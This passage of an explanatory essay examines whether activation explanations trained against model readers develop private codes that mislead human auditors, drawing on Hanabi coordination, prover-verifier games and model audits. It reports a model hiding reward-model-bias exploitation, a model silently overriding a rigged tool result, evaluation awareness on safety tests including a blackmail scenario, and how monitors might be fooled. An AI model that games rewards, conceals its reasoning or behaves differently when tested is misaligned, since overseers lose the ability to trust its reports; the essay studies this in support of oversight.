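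Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take about 1,190 answers. These figures assume independent answers, but a careful reader will tend to be right on many items. If separate groups read the two kinds of explanation, each person gives 20 answers, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the number of answers must grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. For the larger fall, that makes 610 answers, or about 31 people, in each group. The test should also use many different explanations, because some are easy for everybody. Having two people read each of 305 explanations is better than having 20 people read each of 30.

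Running the full crossed design on people would take about twice as many answers in each of the four cells to detect a 10-point effect private to the pair, and so about four times as many overall.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to judge models' written reasoning. Researchers would calibrate a model against human ratings, then have it grade whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning unaided. But people often think they understand when they don't, so it would be safer to calibrate the grader against how well people do on a task.

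### Training against arbitrary conventions

Testing can detect a private convention only after it has formed. Researchers who build game-playing agents have tried to prevent such conventions from forming, because their agents had an extreme version of the problem. Agents usually learn a cooperative game by self-play, in which copies of one agent play together. They learn to play very well with their copies but often play very badly with anyone else. Cooperating with a partner not encountered in training is called zero-shot coordination.

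Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain their remedy with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, a pair trains together and can agree on any of the nine, so it settles on one of them. But a separately trained partner will probably have settled on a different one, so the average score with such a partner is 1/9, or about 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

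Other-Play finds that lever by changing what training rewards:

self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and J is their expected score. A relabelling φ swaps things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine equal levers. When training shuffles those nine levers for one player, a pair that relies on the third lever matches only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays in place.

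Hu and colleagues then tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Self-play agents turn these hints into codes. One agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play the second card". Because the rules treat all five colours alike, Other-Play can shuffle the colours differently for each player, so a code that depends on one colour stops working.

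The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and paired them up:

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

This is the crossed design on a larger scale. Every method produces agents that score about 24 with their own partners, so lack of skill can't explain the score of 2.52 with other partners. The card-prediction task, in which agents also learn to predict whether a card is safe to play, helped slightly more than Other-Play did. This task trains agents to treat hints as information about the cards.

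Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The two agents differed in more than Other-Play, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it still did badly with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that success between AI players need not predict success with humans.

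Other-Play removes only the conventions that its relabellings disturb. One agent in the study used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's own measure, and separately trained agents may then choose different ones.

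Later results with human-like partners were mixed. For their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for people on over 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online site. Other-Play averaged 13.91 with them, and plain self-play averaged 10.16. Half of Other-Play's games reached 19 or more, so the low average reflects many complete failures. Off-belief learning averaged 21.04, close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins scored among themselves. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes off-belief learning as first training agents to read past moves only for their literal content, though later stages may interpret more. The stand-ins learned from players who follow one community's set of strategies, so even this test measures how well an agent fits in with a particular group.

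People may also dislike a partner that scores well. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) gives the example of an Other-Play agent that scored well with other AI players but received poor ratings from humans.

The ordinary word meanings that language models bring to a game don't always help. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light for her partner, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal too. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The players have never agreed what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and finish with 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

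GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time and switched on the light whichever animal it saw. The speakers Savitsky studied were similarly overconfident with their friends.

Other-Play does not carry over directly to explanations. An NLA pair in training could swap "forest" and "market" as freely as two Hanabi colours, but shuffling all such words would destroy their ordinary meanings along with the private ones. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar problem in games, where blocking arbitrary conventions can leave partners with no signal at all. Its agents coordinate by watching what their partner attends to. For explanations, "forest" is the right word because other readers already use it, so training has to include other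 readers.

### Training for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a much weaker model as the other reader. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a small one, the verifier, judged whether each was correct. In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trained on those solutions.

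The sneaky role makes a private code hard to maintain. If a meaningless phrase led the verifier to accept a solution, the sneaky prover could use that phrase too, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it.

The researchers also collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. When the prover was trained with the verifier game, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, though it now solved many more problems. So in this case, writing for a small model also helped people.

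The method worked when the verifier had taken roughly 60 to 1,000 times less computing power to train than the prover. Training was unstable when the verifier had taken 10,000 times less. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions remained hard to read, possibly because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The researchers had not tuned every setting, so other causes are possible, but a reader as capable as the explainer may be a poor choice for training clear explanations.

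In a small pilot that the researchers say may have been flawed, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the first model's original solutions and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They used smaller models than OpenAI's and did not test human readers. The second model has to preserve only the final answer, so it may write a clean proof that has little to do with how the first model got there. Such a proof is fine for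 checking the answer, but it would be a bad explanation of the first model.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) let a weak model take over the writing from a strong one at random moments. The strong model succeeds only if the weak model can continue from what it has written. On school maths, the strong model learned to drop jargon while staying accurate. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to long chains of reasoning.

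### Training with several readers

An explainer can still learn to exploit the habits of a single reader, weak or strong. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three listeners from different companies. They cut off the model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and each listener continued from each cut to an answer. The model earned a point whenever a listener's answer matched its own, up to nine points per problem.

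To test whether the reasoning had become more honest, they added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The table shows how often it did on two sets of problems.

| Listeners during training | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | ZebraLogicBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| Three different models | 59.3% | 70.1% |
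| Three copies of the model itself | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| One of the three models, chosen at random | 56.1% | 68.5% |

Using three different listeners gave the best results on both question sets, but only by about 2 points. The first set has 120 questions, so the differences amount to two or three answers at most. The second set is better evidence because it has 3,259 questions. Another model also rated the reasoning as slightly easier to read (94.1 against 93.2 for the original), but no people did.

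Training with varied partners has not always worked. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of Hanabi agents together, but the agents still failed with outsiders. A group that trains together can settle on its own convention, as Hawkins and colleagues' groups of four did with tangrams.

### What it costs to write for everyone

Strategies that work with strangers give up some reward. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, and removing the wall leaves 5 points instead of 10. Hayler and colleagues gave their models a written rule against any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The models then reliably removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of nine games. But the models also chose safe strategies in games where they could have developed a convention during play.

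An explanation can lose detail in the same way. Every reader understands "the word stop", but EleutherAI's feature activates only when "don't" or "won't" comes before it. If most of a panel ignores that qualification, training will do little to preserve it. Shorter text isn't always easier to use. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest reasoning and ranked last of 12 in how much it helped weaker models, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest and ranked second.

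Teaching the reader is sometimes an alternative to simplifying the text. Dizdarević and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a written description of the Hanabi community's conventions, and its average score with the two-player stand-ins rose from 5.43 to 9.91. It still scored zero in at least half its games, and the description made almost no difference in the three-player game.

Adding more models to a panel helps less than it seems to if they share a bias. If every two readers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n readers are worth only

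n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.6, three readers are worth 1.4 and ten are worth 1.6. However many join, the panel can never be worth more than 1/0.6, or 1.7. Human readers may share fewer of the models' errors, so a few of them could add more than another ten models.

Some readers have to be kept out of training, whoever is on the panel, because an explainer can adapt to any reader that rewards it. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their stand-in partners on their own server and allow each entrant a single run of 1,000 games, so nobody can train against the partners used for the final score.

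## What follows for people who oversee AI systems by reading explanations?

A safety auditor who reads an explanation of a model's activation is an outsider to the pair of models behind it. The explainer learned to write for a model reader, and she has to judge from the same text whether something is wrong with the target model. The worry about her position goes like this:

1. Oversight requires people to form true beliefs about what a model is doing and why.
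2. Developers select explanations, or the models that write them, by scores from model readers.
3. Text can raise such a score without being any use to a person.
4. Therefore a rising score may not mean better oversight.

### Which premises hold

Premise 1 is close to a definition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An automatic safeguard can block an action without anyone forming a belief about that action, but someone still needs a true belief about how often the safeguard is correct.

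The beliefs also have to be specific. As Denamganaï points out, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, and had a judge penalise false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For example, one source text was a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary explainer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty wrote of a "likely university setting". Using the judge only briefly at the end of training worked better.

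Premise 2 is true of NLA training, where the verbalizer's reward comes from the reconstruction score. It is also true of Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions, which were selected by a simulator. But people have some influence too. Anthropic's researchers added the warm start because they had read the garbled output of earlier runs, and this kind of reading amounts to an occasional outside test.

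Premise 3 can hold, since Dingeto's small synthetic pairs developed codes that an independent reader could not use. It is still a conjecture for the large models that people audit, because rewording their explanations has revealed little sign of a code.

There is better evidence that a score can keep rising while explanations become less useful for some audits. Bazzani and Mossing tested explanations at intervals during 12 training runs of 500 steps each, on tasks with known answers. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 read explanations of activations from old prose and had to say which of three eras between 1700 and 1920 the prose came from. In another, Qwen answered maths problems without showing its working, and Opus checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. Every score rose in the first 100 steps. After that, the era and maths scores fell while reconstruction continued to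 improve. Other scores, such as how often Opus could guess a secret word that a model was withholding, kept rising for most of the training.

Opus is not part of the Qwen pair, so an insider's score rose while an outsider's fell. This doesn't necessarily mean the pair had developed a code, because the two readers were doing different tasks. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help more with reconstruction replace details that help little. A person reading the explanations would presumably lose the same information, but the judge in these tests was always a model.

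The conclusion in step 4 is sound as long as it keeps the word "may". A rising score is still some evidence of better explanations, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of three Claude models became more informative as reconstruction improved. On present evidence, the score is a fair guide to whether training has begun to work, but it is poor for deciding when to stop.

The amount of harm a private convention does depends on who reads the explanation. The reader may be a person, a model that reports to a person, or a model that acts without involving a person.

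### When a person reads the explanation

People will usually notice garbled text and ignore it. A code that uses ordinary words, such as "market" to mean "forest", is more dangerous because nothing in the wording will make them suspicious.

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how staff can use explanations they don't fully trust. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five such conversations. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently from early on, while other foreign languages hardly came up at all.

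The model seemed to keep treating the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

That discovery is worth more than another reading of the explanations, because the training data did not come from the verbalizer. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the explanations make the staff 30% confident that faulty data exists and is to blame. If they are right, they have a 90% chance of finding such data, and if they are wrong, a 5% chance of coming across some anyway. Finding it raises their confidence to

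(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

Now suppose they instead ask a second model to read the same explanations. It agrees with them 90% of the time when they are right, but also 70% of the time when they are wrong, because it takes the same misleading words in the same way. Its agreement raises their confidence only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36

A check protects against misleading explanations if a wrong explanation would probably fail it, even one that has convinced many readers. Finding the training data does not quite prove that it caused the odd replies. To prove that, the researchers would have to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the replies stopped.

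In another case from the audit, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

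They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool call and contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. This supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is less direct evidence about whether the model meant to deceive. The check also isn't wholly independent of explanations, because somebody, often a model, has to write the features' labels.

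Checks like these catch false leads, but they don't help with a problem missing from the explanations, because nobody then has a hypothesis to check. The computation needed to produce explanations makes such gaps more likely. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

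### When a model reads it and reports to a person

Models can search, group and summarise far more explanations than a person can read. If the reading model shares a private convention with the explainer, it may even translate the explanations into plain English. But the reading model may also misread the explanations and still write a fluent report. The report is itself an explanation, written by the reading model for a person, so it needs its own outside test. Researchers could give some people the report and others only the transcript, then ask both groups questions about the target model that have known answers.

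Anthropic used a grader model to read explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in Opus 4.6's responses. They counted the transcript as "aware" if the grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

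This agreement is good evidence that the grader sorts explanations as those two people do, but it is no evidence that the explanations are true. It also leaves room for too many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of explanations, independently of one another, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

of transcripts in which no explanation referred to a test. Ordinary use of the model provides the missing reassurance. The grader flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On the same assumption of independence, that puts false alarms in such transcripts below one explanation in a thousand.

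The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned in its own text that it was being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, the measure was 26%, according to Anthropic.

The researchers could not check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote test prompts to look like real requests, the measure fell or stayed level, but it would also fall if the verbalizer were only recognising exam-like wording. They also pushed the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure moved accordingly. This is stronger evidence because the prompt stayed the same. However, the explanations could be describing the added direction whether or not the model was using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using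 the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

On one evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. The explanations revealed this suspicion less often than the transcript did. Explanations of fifty random tokens can easily miss a short passage in a response of several thousand. An overseer who read only a summary of the explanations could have missed something the model had written in plain English.

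Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations help a model carry out a whole investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if its report showed that the target knew its odd habits exploited these biases.

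Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time. The explanations therefore helped, but most investigations still failed, and agents with explanations did not find significantly more odd habits. When agents could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, a query such as "reward model" turned up the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

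The NLA began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its information about the Oxford paper may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was describing. This isn't a problem for uncovering the secret, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the misbehaving model was computing when it added the chocolate.

The explainer, auditor and grader were all Claude models, which could in principle have helped them understand one another. The wins are probably not due to a private code shared by the models, because a winning report had to state the root cause in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded it against a fixed rubric that two researchers had tuned on 22 reports. But the win rate only measures how often reports contain the root cause, so it doesn't show whether people reading them would learn it.

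### When a model reads it and acts

A monitor can also act on an explanation directly, for instance by stopping an agent before it deletes a file. Private conventions do the least harm from day to day in this use, because a monitor that correctly takes "market" to mean "forest" will make the right decision even if no person understands why.

If the developer replaces the monitor with a newer model, the new monitor lacks the background that the old one shared with the explainer, like the new hire reading "did a Marek". The developer should therefore test the new monitor on the old explainer's text before any replacement. The stored explanations may also mislead someone who later investigates why the monitor stopped one action and allowed another.

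The developer can judge such a monitor by how often it catches planted cases of misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases, the developer needs 59 independent test cases with no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The figure applies only to real misbehaviour that resembles the planted kind.

Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for turning activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey writes that the team is investing in them anyway because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers may learn less from reading outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models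 at solving problems without written steps.

For now, explanations that raise no concerns should not be anyone's main reason for believing that a model is safe, though a worrying explanation is still a good reason to investigate.

### Usefulness, jargon and learning the vocabulary

One objection is that an explanation succeeds if it helps a model we trust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favours measuring progress by empirical feedback, and by that standard a code that improves results counts as progress. Explanations can help a model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the era of a prose excerpt and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text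 itself.

But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from the explanations, so an overseer who has Opus would gain little from the explanations on these questions. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's theory gives a reason to expect such results, because it holds that an explanation can help someone who already has the transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open. The fair baseline for an overseer is therefore a strong model with the transcript and no explanation.

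The objection is right where people can count a monitor's successes and failures, but it is much weaker for rare or novel misbehaviour, where there is little to count. Calling the reader "trusted" does not help, because people need evidence for that trust, and the evidence can't be a report that only the same model can check.

Specialists' jargon is also opaque to outsiders, and hospitals could hardly do without it. But newcomers can look up its terms, and colleagues will probably correct anyone who misuses one. Neither safeguard exists for a code that only an explainer and its reader share. Readers can also tell when they don't understand an unfamiliar abbreviation, but they have no sign that a familiar word like "market" is being used in a special sense. Jargon does cause harm when the intended reader is an outsider, as when general practitioners misread discharge letters.

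People can also learn how a model writes, much as newcomers to the tangram game learned a pair's names. The vocabulary may last for a while, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA trained on an early version of a model usually works on later versions too, though they haven't studied this carefully.

The tangram players, however, found out about their mistakes after each round. An auditor gets similar feedback on claims about the input, because she can compare them with the transcript. She can't check claims about what the model intends or believes, except in experiments where researchers have planted the answer. She could learn from the transcripts that "market" means "forest", but not what the explainer means by "the model has decided to comply".
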